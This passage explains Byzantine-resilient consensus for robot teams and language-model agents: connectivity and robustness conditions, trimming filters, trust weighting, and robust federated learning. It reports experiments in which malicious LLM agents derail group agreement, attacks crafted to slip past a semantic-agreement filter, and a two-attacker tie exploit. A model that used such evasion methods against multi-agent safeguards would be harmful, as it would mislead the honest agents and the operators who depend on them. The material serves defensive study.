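A network needs connectivity of at least k + 1 to identify k faulty agents that fail independently, and at least 2k + 1 to identify k malicious agents that collude. The loop, with connectivity 4, can identify three robots that fail independently but only one malicious robot. The ring, with connectivity 2, can identify one faulty robot but no malicious ones.

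The difference arises because bad agents can make another agent look guilty only by sending values that satisfy an exact equation in every round. Agents that know the state of the network and work together can calculate these values, but independent breakdowns would almost never produce them. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore call a set of agents malicious if some other set could have produced the same observations, and faulty otherwise. These definitions don't depend on motive, so a hijacked robot that broadcasts random numbers counts as faulty.

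Detecting misbehavior is easier than identifying the agents responsible. In a network of connectivity k, honest agents can generally detect the presence of up to k − 1 misbehaving agents of either kind. If three robots on the loop colluded, the honest robots would detect the misbehavior but might blame the wrong robots.

These results depend on strong conditions:

- **Every agent sends all its neighbours the same message.** This matters most in a complete network, where everyone receives every starting value directly in the first round. There an honest robot can identify all six others as misbehaving, whereas the limit for agreement among Byzantine robots is two.

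- **The weights are not an unlucky choice.** The theorems hold for almost all weights. The depot's equal weights might be an exception, but a tiny random change to them would restore the guarantee with probability one.

- **Every agent knows the whole network and can afford the calculation.** The method needs filters for every group of k + 1 other agents. To find three faults, a robot has to cover 15 such groups in a team of seven, but about 3.8 million in a team of a hundred.

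Even when all the conditions hold, a robot can report a false starting value and then follow the rule perfectly. If robot 7 reports a starting speed of 5 m/s instead of 2.2, no residual appears, and the common speed rises from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s. The honest robots can detect this only if they know which starting speeds are plausible.

### When agents know only their neighbours

In a large or changing network, agents rarely know who is linked to whom, so many designs use a trimming filter, which needs only the neighbours' values and a value for f. Connectivity doesn't show whether such a filter will work, as in the earlier example of two honest teams of four robots that never agreed. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes the same stalemate in a network with connectivity 5, which is enough to tolerate two Byzantine members if the method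 lets agents know the whole network.

LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a measure called r-robustness to rule out such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two groups don't have to include every agent in the network. The agent with r outside neighbours receives so many outside values that the filter can't discard them all, so its own value changes.

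A common test is whether the network is (2f + 1)-robust. If it is, the filter works even when every honest agent has up to f bad neighbours. Pirani and colleagues report that 2f-robustness is not enough, since for every f there is a 2f-robust network in which the filter fails.

An agent that hears from enough outsiders may itself be bad, so LeBlanc and colleagues defined (r, s)-robustness, which takes into account how many agents do. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every pair of groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. If the whole network has at most f bad agents and each tells all its neighbours the same thing, the filter works if and only if the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust.

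The depot's loop fails the common test for f = 1, which requires it to be 3-robust. If robots 1, 2 and 3 form one group and the other four form a second, no robot in either group has three neighbours outside its group. Robot 1's outside neighbours are robots 6 and 7, robot 2's are 4 and 7, and robot 3's are 4 and 5.

Yet the loop passes the exact test for one consistent liar, which requires (2, 2)-robustness, so an engineer who used only the common test would have rejected a network that works. The loop passes because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members. Each member has four neighbours, and at most two of them can be in its own group, so at least two are outside.

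For fully Byzantine agents, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang found a related exact condition in 2012, which Anand and Pappas restate. It applies to every way of dividing the agents into a suspect group of at most f, a left group, a right group and a centre, with at least one agent each in the left and right groups. In every such division, some agent on the left must have at least f + 1 neighbours in the centre and right combined, or some agent on the right must have at least f + 1 in the centre and left combined.

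The loop meets this condition for f = 1. With one suspect set aside, the smaller of the left and right groups has at most three robots. If it has one or two, each member has at most one neighbour in its own group and at most one suspect neighbour, which leaves at least two others. If it has three, the opposite group also has three and the centre is empty. The condition could then fail only if those three robots and the suspect were all neighbours of each other. This can't happen because any four robots on the loop include two that are three places apart, and those two aren't neighbours. The trimming filter can therefore tolerate one Byzantine robot on this loop, the most that any method without signatures can tolerate.

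Counting bad agents per neighbourhood makes the test harder to pass. On the hundred-robot loop, suppose that robots 1 to 49 propose 1 m/s, robots 51 to 99 propose 2 m/s, and robots 50 and 100 are Byzantine. No honest robot hears more than one Byzantine robot. If robots can send different messages to different neighbours, the Byzantine robots can tell each neighbour the speed it already has. Robot 49 then hears only one different value, from robot 51, and the filter discards it. The same happens around robot 100, so the two halves never agree. A better method wouldn't help, because tolerating two Byzantine robots requires connectivity 5 and the loop has only 4.

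Agents also need more neighbours when they have to agree on more than one number. Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2022), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints*, combine neighbours' values in a way that excludes the Byzantine ones. To agree on a value with d components using their method, each agent needs at least (d + 1)f + 2 values, counting its own, when up to f neighbours are Byzantine. A robot on the loop has five values. With one Byzantine neighbour, that is enough to agree on a meeting point on the depot floor, but a point in three dimensions would require six.

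### Why robustness is hard to check

Connectivity is quick to compute, but robustness is harder to check because it is a condition on every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots. Seven robots form 966 such pairs, which a computer can check instantly. Twenty robots form about 1.7 billion, and each extra robot roughly triples the number.

Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, report that determining the robustness of an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and that testing for a given level is coNP-complete. In practice, a failure is easier to prove than a pass. One bad pair of groups, such as robots 1 to 3 against robots 4 to 7, proves that the loop isn't 3-robust. Nobody knows of an equally short proof that works for every network that passes, and every known algorithm can require an impractically long search on large networks. *Determining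 r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) recasts the search as a standard optimisation problem, so an engineer can use existing software, but it may not finish in time on a large network.

It is often easier to build a network whose robustness follows from its pattern of links. Usevitch and Panagou prove that if agents stand in a circle and each hears the k agents ahead of it, the network's robustness is at least k/2, rounded up, however many agents there are. On the hundred-robot loop, each robot could listen to the five robots ahead instead of two ahead and two behind. With this one extra incoming link per robot, the network would be 3-robust and pass the common test for one bad neighbour. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) addresses how to build robust networks with as few links as possible.

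Before testing language-model agents on an incomplete network, Anand and Pappas checked every way of dividing the agents into groups and found that the network met the exact Byzantine condition for up to four Byzantine agents but not for five. The honest agents usually agreed when there were at most four Byzantine agents, and agreed less often when there were more. On a complete network, though, agents with a trimming filter kept agreeing after the number of Byzantine agents had passed the 3f + 1 limit. Past that limit, some adversary can prevent agreement, but the crude ones in this experiment would not necessarily be able to.

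### The three layouts compared

A trimming filter works poorly on the ring even when no robot is bad. Suppose robots 1 to 7 start at 1.0, 1.2 and so on up to 2.2 m/s, and each robot's filter discards the highest value above its own speed and the lowest value below it. Robots 2 to 6 each have one faster and one slower neighbour, so they discard both values and never change speed. Robot 1 drifts up to 1.2 m/s and robot 7 drifts down to 2.0 m/s, and the group stays at those speeds without reaching agreement. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) warns of the same problem for robots with so few neighbours that the filter leaves them nothing to average.

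The table shows how many bad agents each layout can survive or identify. The signatures row assumes a known limit on delays, and the identification rows assume that the conditions in Pasqualetti and colleagues' theorems hold.

| | Ring | Depot's loop | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way links | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Connectivity | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Byzantine robots survived, best method | 0 | 1 | 2 |
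| Bad robots survived with signatures | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent faults identified | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Colluding malicious robots identified | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest r for which it is r-robust | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Consistent liars survived by the filter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Byzantine robots survived by the filter | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The complete network can survive two Byzantine robots, but it also fails the common test for f = 2. The test requires the network to be 5-robust, and no network of seven robots can be more than 4-robust. The complete network survives three consistent liars because it is (4, 4)-robust, since each robot in a group of at most three hears from at least four robots outside the group.

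The complete network has seven more links than the loop and tolerates two Byzantine robots instead of one. Tolerating two requires all seven robots to be present. When one leaves to charge, or the others exclude it as a suspect, the remaining six can tolerate only one Byzantine robot, even if they all hear each other. A depot that needs f = 2 throughout the shift has to keep a spare robot on the track or stop the convoy whenever fewer than seven are running.

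## Choosing a rule for reaching agreement

A network that passes these checks makes agreement possible, but the robots still need a rule for turning the messages they receive into a decision. Engineers mainly choose among three kinds of rule. In an exact voting protocol, the robots cross-check each other's messages until all the honest ones hold an identical value. With a trimming filter, each robot discards extreme values and averages the rest. In trust-weighted averaging, each robot estimates which neighbours are genuine and ignores the others.

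The same example can show how all three work. Seven robots that all hear each other must choose a meeting point along an aisle. Six honest robots propose 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 metres from the door, which average 12, and a bad robot claims 40. If every robot averages all seven values, the group meets at 16 metres, farther out than any honest robot proposed.

### Exact voting

The protocol in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" settles one robot's proposal at a time. It needs three rounds to tolerate two Byzantine robots. The proposer sends its figure to the six others. Each of them tells the other five what it heard, and each of those five passes that report to the remaining four. Each honest robot then takes a majority of the last reports to settle what each robot claimed to have heard, and a majority of those claims to settle what the proposer sent. All honest robots end with the same figure,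 even if the proposer sent each of them a different one.

After doing this for all seven proposals, the honest robots have identical lists and can apply the same formula to them. The median is 12. If at most two of the seven values are bad, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest proposals.

The drawback is the number of messages. One proposal takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 individually addressed messages, and all seven take 1,092. A group of ten robots that has to tolerate three Byzantine members would need 36,090.

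Protocols with a leader and digital signatures need fewer messages. In PBFT, the leader sends a proposal to the six other robots, and each of them repeats it to everyone else. Once a robot holds five matching copies, counting the leader's and its own, it announces that it is ready to commit. It decides once five robots have announced the same. This takes 6 + 36 + 42 = 84 messages if the leader is honest and messages arrive on time. Otherwise the robots have to replace the leader, which takes more messages.

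PBFT makes the honest robots accept the same proposal, but a bad leader can propose 40. The depot could require the leader to attach five signed proposals and use their median. At most two of the five can be bad, so the median again lies within the honest range.

Exact voting is the natural choice when averaging the agents' positions makes no sense, as when two robots disagree about which of them enters a crossing first. However, Pirani and colleagues point out that on incomplete networks, the classical exact methods require every agent to know the whole network layout and carry out complex calculations.

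### The trimming filter, step by step

The best-known trimming filter is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, which LeBlanc and colleagues analysed in their work on robustness. In each round, every honest robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the f largest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
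3. Among the values below its own, it discards the f smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

One of the robots at 12 receives 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and the false 40. With f = 1, it discards the highest value, 40, and the lowest, 10. With equal weights, its new value is the average of the remaining four values and its own 12, which is (11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 12)/5 = 12.4.

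An older filter, MSR, removes extreme values whether or not they are more extreme than the robot's own. W-MSR removes only values more extreme than the robot's own, as *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) explains. Under W-MSR, the robot at 10 has no lower values to discard, so it drops only the 40 and moves to 12.0. The other five honest robots all move to 12.4. After a second round, the six are less than 0.07 metres apart, and they approach 12.4 if the bad robot keeps claiming 40.

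A less obvious lie can still affect the result. If the bad robot claims 14, the robot at 12 discards one of the two 14s and keeps the other, so it again moves to 12.4. A claim of 13 moves it to 12.2. Any claim of 14 or more gives 12.4, and any claim of 10 or less gives 11.6. The bad robot can therefore choose where between 11.6 and 12.4 the other robot goes, but it can't move it outside that range.

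The same limit holds in general. Suppose at most f of a robot's neighbours are bad, and a bad value above the robot's own survives the filter. The robot must have discarded f other values at least as high. At most f − 1 of those came from bad neighbours, so at least one was honest, and the surviving value is no higher than that honest one. The same argument applies to bad values below the robot's own. Every value in the average therefore lies within the range of honest values, and so does the average. In a sufficiently robust network, the honest robots also converge.

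The robot doesn't have to identify which neighbour is sending false values, as Usevitch and Panagou note, but it does need a correct upper limit on how many neighbours are bad. If the robot that proposed 14 also turns bad and reports 40 as well, a filter with f = 1 removes only one of the two false values, and the robot at 12 moves to 17.6.

The filter can also discard a true warning. Suppose no robot is compromised, and the seventh proposes 40 because it alone has seen that the first 30 metres of the aisle are blocked. The other robots discard its proposal as they would a false one and settle near 12.4, in the blocked part. A depot that uses the filter for meeting points therefore needs a separate channel for reports of obstacles, with its own checks.

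When robots must agree on a position on a floor, they can run the filter separately on each coordinate, but this only keeps the result inside a rectangle around the honest proposals. If three honest robots propose (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the group could settle at (3, 3), which is outside the triangle between them and perhaps behind a wall. Pirani and colleagues describe methods that keep the result inside the triangle. Some are computationally hard in practice, and the faster approximations tolerate fewer bad agents.

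Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, extend W-MSR and show that the network can have fewer links if agents also receive values relayed from beyond their immediate neighbours. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, verify W-MSR with Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They describe their work as the first formal proof of an algorithm whose agents approach agreement without reaching it exactly. Such checks may become more important if language models start to design protocols, which is the aim of *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026).

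### Weighing neighbours by trust

Exact voting and trimming both depend on a limit to the number of bad agents. An intruder with a single radio can break that limit through a Sybil attack, in which one machine poses as many. If the limit is f = 2, inventing three robots is enough to exceed it.

A receiver can use radio signals to detect the invented robots. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) describes how it can measure the directions from which a signal arrives. Messages from one transmitter arrive with nearly the same pattern, so three supposed robots with a single pattern are probably one machine. The receiver uses these patterns to calculate a trust value between 0 and 1 for each link. Individual values are noisy, but they are informative if they average above 0.5 for genuine links and below 0.5 for false ones.

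Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, use these readings in a two-stage rule. The robots first collect trust values without changing their proposals. They then start averaging, giving equal weight to the neighbours they trust and none to the others, and they update which neighbours they trust as more readings arrive. In the aisle example, a robot that rejects the false 40 and trusts everyone else moves straight to 12. If it mistakenly trusts all six neighbours, it moves to 16.

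A longer first stage can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each reading is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and a robot judges each neighbour by the majority of its readings. It misjudges a given neighbour 20% of the time after one reading, 1.2% after 11 and 0.1% after 21. Real readings may not be independent, though. A metal shelf that distorts a signal once will probably distort it again, and a longer first stage won't correct that.

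Yemini and colleagues prove that, if the readings are informative, the honest agents converge with probability one even when the number of bad agents exceeds half the network's connectivity, which is the limit of the classical guarantees. The honest agents must still be able to reach each other once they ignore the rest. The guarantee about the final value is weaker than the filter's. Gil and colleagues note that the final value lies within the range of all the starting values, including those of the bad agents. A longer first stage makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

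A radio pattern shows where a message came from, not whether it is true. If robot 7's controller jams, the robot still passes the test because it has one real radio in one real place. Gil and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a measure of trust should also consider an agent's behaviour. Sensors can also be deceived, and Gil and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made non-existent people appear on a radar. Programs that exchange messages over the internet usually offer no comparable physical signal.

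Because the two defences cover different attacks, the depot could use both: radio patterns to exclude invented robots, and a trimming filter to guard against real robots that send false values. The limit f would then apply only to physical robots, which are harder for an attacker to add than invented ones.

| | Exact voting | Trimming filter (W-MSR) | Trust-weighted averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest robots' final values | Identical | Closer and closer | Closer and closer |
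| Meeting point in the example | 12 with the median | 12.4 | 12 if all trust judgements are right |
| Can a lie pull the result outside the honest range? | Not with the median | No | Yes, if a robot trusts the liar |
| Messages among seven robots | 1,092, or 84 for one signed proposal | 42 per round | 42 per round, plus signal measurements |
| Bad robots among seven | At most 2, or 3 with signatures and a limit on delays | Depends on the network's robustness | No fixed limit |
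| Main assumption | Timely messages | A correct f for each neighbourhood | Informative trust readings |

Radio narrows the difference in the number of messages because one broadcast reaches all six neighbours, so the 42 messages per round become seven broadcasts. The filter is usually enough for agreeing on a common speed, where a difference of a few centimetres per second does no harm. The extra messages of exact voting are easier to justify for deciding access to a crossing.

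### When language models work out the rule themselves

Designers of language-model agents often supply none of these rules. They describe the goal in a prompt and leave the agents to reach agreement through conversation. Berdoz and colleagues tested this approach in the number games described earlier, and 41.6% of the groups without an adversary reached valid consensus.

In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Each configuration had 25 runs. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%, so model size mattered even on this simple task.

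Adding a warning about malicious peers to the prompt, which cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, also roughly doubled the time its agents needed to agree. The prompt without the warning told the agents that everyone was honest, so the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with a prompt that didn't mention the subject. Still, none of these games included an adversary, so the warning could only do harm.

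Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the rate of consensus. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong value. The stopping rule, which requires two thirds of the agents to vote to stop, may have contributed. With three or four malicious agents, that means at least eight votes, so if the malicious agents keep voting to continue, every honest agent has to vote to stop. Honest agents in a classical protocol vote as soon as the rule requires it, whereas a language model may delay. The malicious agents sent everyone the same message and followed only one strategy, so a more capable adversary could do more damage.

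Agreement is harder to reach when agents have conflicting preferences. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. In most games, half the agents earned £0.20 if the group chose red and £0.15 if it chose blue, and the other half had the reverse payoffs. No agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed. Six openly available models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games (about 8%), even though none of the agents was an adversary. In comparable experiments with people, success rates ranged from 18% to 95%.

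Those six models date from 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. It changed colour more readily when most of its neighbours disagreed, and it used its messages to describe what was happening farther away in the network. The older models' low rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, although GPT-5.6 Sol played in only some of the conditions, so its overall rate isn't directly comparable.

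Even GPT-5.6 Sol agents often failed to agree in one network layout, where the 36 agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between the groups. They never agreed in 30 games without messages, and agreed in 18 of 30 when they could message their neighbours. In the other two layouts they agreed in 23 to 30 of 30 games. Agents that follow their neighbours' majority can get stuck when each small group has settled on its own colour. The two honest robot teams with a trimming filter failed for much the same reason, because each robot heard too little from outside its team.

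More ways to communicate didn't always help agents agree. Mistral Large reached agreement in 28 of 30 games when each message went to the whole network, but in only 13 after Jones and colleagues added the option of writing to a single neighbour. Private messages were also associated with less agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol. A designer who wants one decision may do better with a single public channel than with both public and private channels.

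Readiness to follow a majority has a drawback that couldn't be observed in these games. Jones and colleagues caution that it might be undesirable in a swarm of misaligned agents. It could also help an adversary who controls enough agents to surround an honest one with a false majority.

Some groups fail because agents stop too early. In one task from *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that each hold part of the data, 49 of 50 agents submitted 619 and the last submitted 631. In another, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, although 86 chose the same one. One agent submitted after receiving data from only 28 of the 100 agents. Neither group reached consensus, though a majority vote would have produced a single answer in both tasks. A group of ten avoided the problem by having each agent check its understanding with two neighbours before submitting, which required extra messages.

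### Putting a filter in front of the model

A designer can also let conventional software handle part of the agreement. In the experiment described earlier, Anand and Pappas used a filter that deleted the f highest and f lowest numbers from the messages before each honest agent's model, Llama-3.2-3B, read them. The filter raised agreement on complete networks to about 100%.

W-MSR's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to this arrangement, because the proof assumes that an agent averages the remaining values, whereas the model can write any number. The prompt instructed the model to move towards the bulk of the other proposals, and in these experiments it evidently did so well enough.

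The filter helped most when the model's output was most random. At the highest of three randomness settings, groups with two malicious agents reached agreement in none of ten trials without the filter and in every trial with it. Even with no malicious agents, setting the filter to discard the six highest and six lowest values raised agreement from six trials in ten to all ten. There were no lies to remove, so the benefit must have come from showing the agents a narrower set of numbers. Here, a defence against compromise also reduced coordination failures, the opposite of what happened with the blocked aisle.

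The experiments used few trials. Ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72% at the 95% confidence level. The main experiment used 30 trials per setting. On a densely linked but incomplete network, the filter added little because the unfiltered agents already agreed in most trials. The malicious agents also didn't know about the filter, which could easily remove their extreme values.

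Most tasks for language models don't have numerical answers that a filter can sort, so Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, sort answers by judged quality instead. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to F of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest, where F is the limit on unreliable neighbours. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the agents repeat the process for six rounds.

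An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence each sender reports in its own answer. In the tests, the malicious agents gave wrong answers and always reported full confidence. The table shows how often the stronger honest agents were right before and after the six rounds, in groups of seven where each agent received messages from all the others.

| Test | Stronger model | CP-WBFT, before and after | Lee and colleagues' method, before and after |
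|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT-25, contest mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |

The HMMT-25 groups contained three malicious agents. The other groups contained one malicious agent and two honest agents with a weaker model, which also counted towards F = 3 because they made frequent errors. The filter does not distinguish malicious agents from error-prone ones because it scores an answer regardless of why it might be wrong.

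Three unreliable agents out of seven exceed the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement, but that limit applies when agents can't tell from a message whether it is true. Here, each agent can work on the problem and judge the answers itself. The method also aims for correct answers and doesn't guarantee that all agents give the same one.

CP-WBFT is weak against false confidence, so the comparison favours the new method. Even with the filter, the stronger agents became slightly less accurate in four of the five tests. Talking to the group mainly helped the weaker agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. If every agent can solve the problem alone, a vote without discussion might be safer and would certainly use fewer model calls. Seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven if each answers once.

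The method also depends on the agents' good judgement. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents, and only one kind of attack.

### Agreeing on text

Numbers are easy to compare and put in order, but text is not. If one honest agent writes "meet at the north gate" and another writes "gather by the northern gate", they agree, but a voting protocol that collects signatures on identical text will count two different proposals. A trimming filter won't work either, because there is no highest or lowest sentence to remove.

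One solution is to ask another model whether the answers match. The judge in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has instructions to accept abbreviations and different spellings, but not a different date, number or name. The whole group then depends on that judge, and if it errs or an adversary takes it over, having more honest agents doesn't help.

Another solution is for the agents to vote for a representative instead of a text. In one game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a representative needs at least three quarters of the votes, and the group submits whatever answer that agent holds when elected. Votes for names are easy to count exactly, but the voters may not know the representative's current answer, since each agent sees only the messages sent to it directly.

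In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agreement in meaning. Their protocol converts each agent's answer into a point, with similar texts close together, and accepts a group of answers only if they lie within a fixed angle of a central one. They tested it against attacks that kept the expected verdict but corrupted the reasoning behind it.

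The honest answers varied too much for the protocol's limit of 0.65 radians. One in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while 90% of the attacks written to evade detection fell within the limit. A filter strict enough to exclude those attacks would also have excluded many honest agents. Some attacks on joint learning exploit the same weakness by keeping malicious updates within the normal variation of honest ones.

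Changing what the agents could write worked better than changing the protocol. When Xu and colleagues imposed a tighter output format, the spread of honest answers shrank about twentyfold while the attacks stayed as far away as before, so a filter could tell the two apart. A simple comparison of wording also detected attacks better than the model that turned texts into points. With both methods set to reject 5% of honest answers, the wording comparison caught 38% to 80% of attacks, while the model caught at most 8%. For the depot, a form with fields for place, time and reason would be easier to protect than a free-text message.

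Even a vote with only a few allowed answers can produce a bad result when the count is close. Xu and colleagues found this flaw in their own protocol. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim. Five said it was insufficient and three said it supported the claim. Two malicious agents sided with the three and created a tie, which the published rules resolved in favour of "support". Five agents were also enough to sign a valid certificate, so the two attackers made the honest minority's view the official decision. The repaired protocol makes no decision unless one answer leads by at least one vote. In tests with attackers that couldn't see the honest answers first, this change caused the share of rounds that reached a decision to fall by two percentage points.

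## Protecting what agents learn together

Agents that train a model together exchange numbers over thousands of rounds, rather than settling one decision at a time as they do when agreeing on a speed or a meeting point. A small error in each round can build up in the finished model. Honest agents also hold different data, so they often have good reason to send very different numbers.

### How agents train one model

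Suppose five depots want a model that predicts a robot's braking distance. The model contains numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on recorded data. The gradient shows how the loss changes with each parameter, so a depot can reduce the loss on its own data by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient computed from that data.

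Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, write joint training as two steps that the agents repeat:

yᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − α · ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t))

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/n) · Σⱼ yⱼ(t+1)

Here xᵢ(t) is depot i's copy of the parameters in round t, ∇fᵢ is the gradient of its loss, α is the step size and n is the number of depots. Each depot trains on its own braking records, which never leave the depot, and then all the depots adopt the average of the results.

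In federated learning, a server does the averaging. Google uses this method to train predictive keyboards for phones. The standard algorithm, FedAvg, sends fewer messages by picking a random subset of agents in each round and having each take several training steps before reporting. Without a server, agents average with their neighbours, as the depot's robots did to agree on a speed.

Averaging agents' updates offers no protection against a false one. An attacker who wants the mean of n updates to equal m can send n × m minus the sum of the others. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes how one Byzantine agent can ruin the training of a whole group this way. The same attack works without a server. According to *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), a Byzantine neighbour can drive an agent's update to any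 value, and the agent then passes the damage on to its own neighbours.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

An aggregation rule combines the agents' updates into one. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several replacements for the mean, three of which are still common baselines. In the formulas, xᵢₖ is agent i's update to parameter k, and f is again the limit on bad agents.

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter, the server takes the middle value: median(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ).

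- **Coordinate-wise trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server sorts the values as x₍₁₎ₖ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ₖ, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest: (1/(n − 2f)) · Σ x₍ⱼ₎ₖ, for j from f + 1 to n − f. Yin and colleagues analysed this rule and the median in 2018.

- **Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues introduced this rule in 2017. The server gives each update the score s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to xᵢ. It then uses the single update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

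Suppose four honest depots propose changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0 to one parameter, and an attacker at a fifth depot sends −20. One honest depot proposes 5.0 because it has an outdoor ramp that ices over, and robots need much more room to brake there. The mean of the four honest proposals is 2.0.

| Rule, with f = 1 | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | −2.4 | 4.4 |
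| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the two updates nearest to it. The update of 1.0 scores 0.08, those of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.20 each, the icy depot's scores 30.44, and the attacker's scores 873.64.

All three rules stop the attack, but they also discard the information about ice. The median would still be 1.0 even if the icy depot had sent 50. The finished model would fit the four ordinary depots and could make robots brake too late on the ramp, although nobody had tampered with the icy depot's data.

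Combining updates one parameter at a time can produce a result that suits none of the agents. If three honest agents propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. Krum avoids this by choosing one agent's complete update, but it ignores what all the others learned.

### The limit set by differing data

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, rate an aggregation rule by a number κ (kappa). Whatever the bad agents send, the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates must be at most κ times the variance of those updates. A smaller κ is better, and a rule that always returned that mean would have κ = 0.

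No rule can achieve that using only the updates. Suppose four agents send 0 and one sends 1, and at most one of the five is bad. If the bad agent sent the 1, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule must return 0. If the bad agent sent one of the zeros, the server receives the same five numbers and again returns 0. The honest mean is then 1/4, so the squared error is 1/16 and the honest variance is 3/16, which means κ is at least 1/3. The same argument for n agents with f bad ones gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), the limit that Ruan and colleagues cite.

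In the braking example, the honest updates have a variance of 3.02. Even the best possible κ of 1/3 allows an error of √(3.02/3), or about 1.0, which is as large as the error from the three rules. A different formula could do better on these numbers, but it couldn't guarantee a smaller error for every set of updates with the same variance.

Allouah and colleagues proposed one such formula in 2023, in *Fixing by Mixing*. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. For all four honest depots this average is 2.0, because −20 is the farthest value from each of them and is left out. The median of the mixed updates is then also 2.0, so the result still reflects the icy depot's update. But if the attacker sends −1 instead of −20, −1 is closer than 5.0 to the three ordinary depots' updates. Their averages then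 include the false update and leave out the icy depot's, and the median of the mixed updates falls to 0.5, whereas the plain median would have stayed at 1.0.

Training for longer doesn't remove the limit. Ruan and colleagues describe the differences between honest agents with two numbers, G and B. The average squared distance between the agents' gradients and the honest mean gradient is at most G² plus B² times the squared length of that mean gradient. After T rounds, the average squared gradient of the honest loss, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at most of the order of

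(Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²) / ((1 − κB²)√T) + κG² / (1 − κB²)

Here Δ₀ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and σ² is the noise from agents calculating gradients on small samples of their data. Only the first term shrinks as T grows. With κ = 1/3 and B = 0, the remaining error is on the order of G²/3. Raising B to 1 increases it to G²/2, and the guarantee disappears as κB² approaches 1.

This bound holds when agents use momentum, meaning that each sends a running average of its recent gradients. Without momentum, the noise adds a lasting error of κσ²/(1 − κB²). A running average smooths out noise that changes from round to round, but it doesn't remove the difference between the icy depot's data and the others', which is the same every round.

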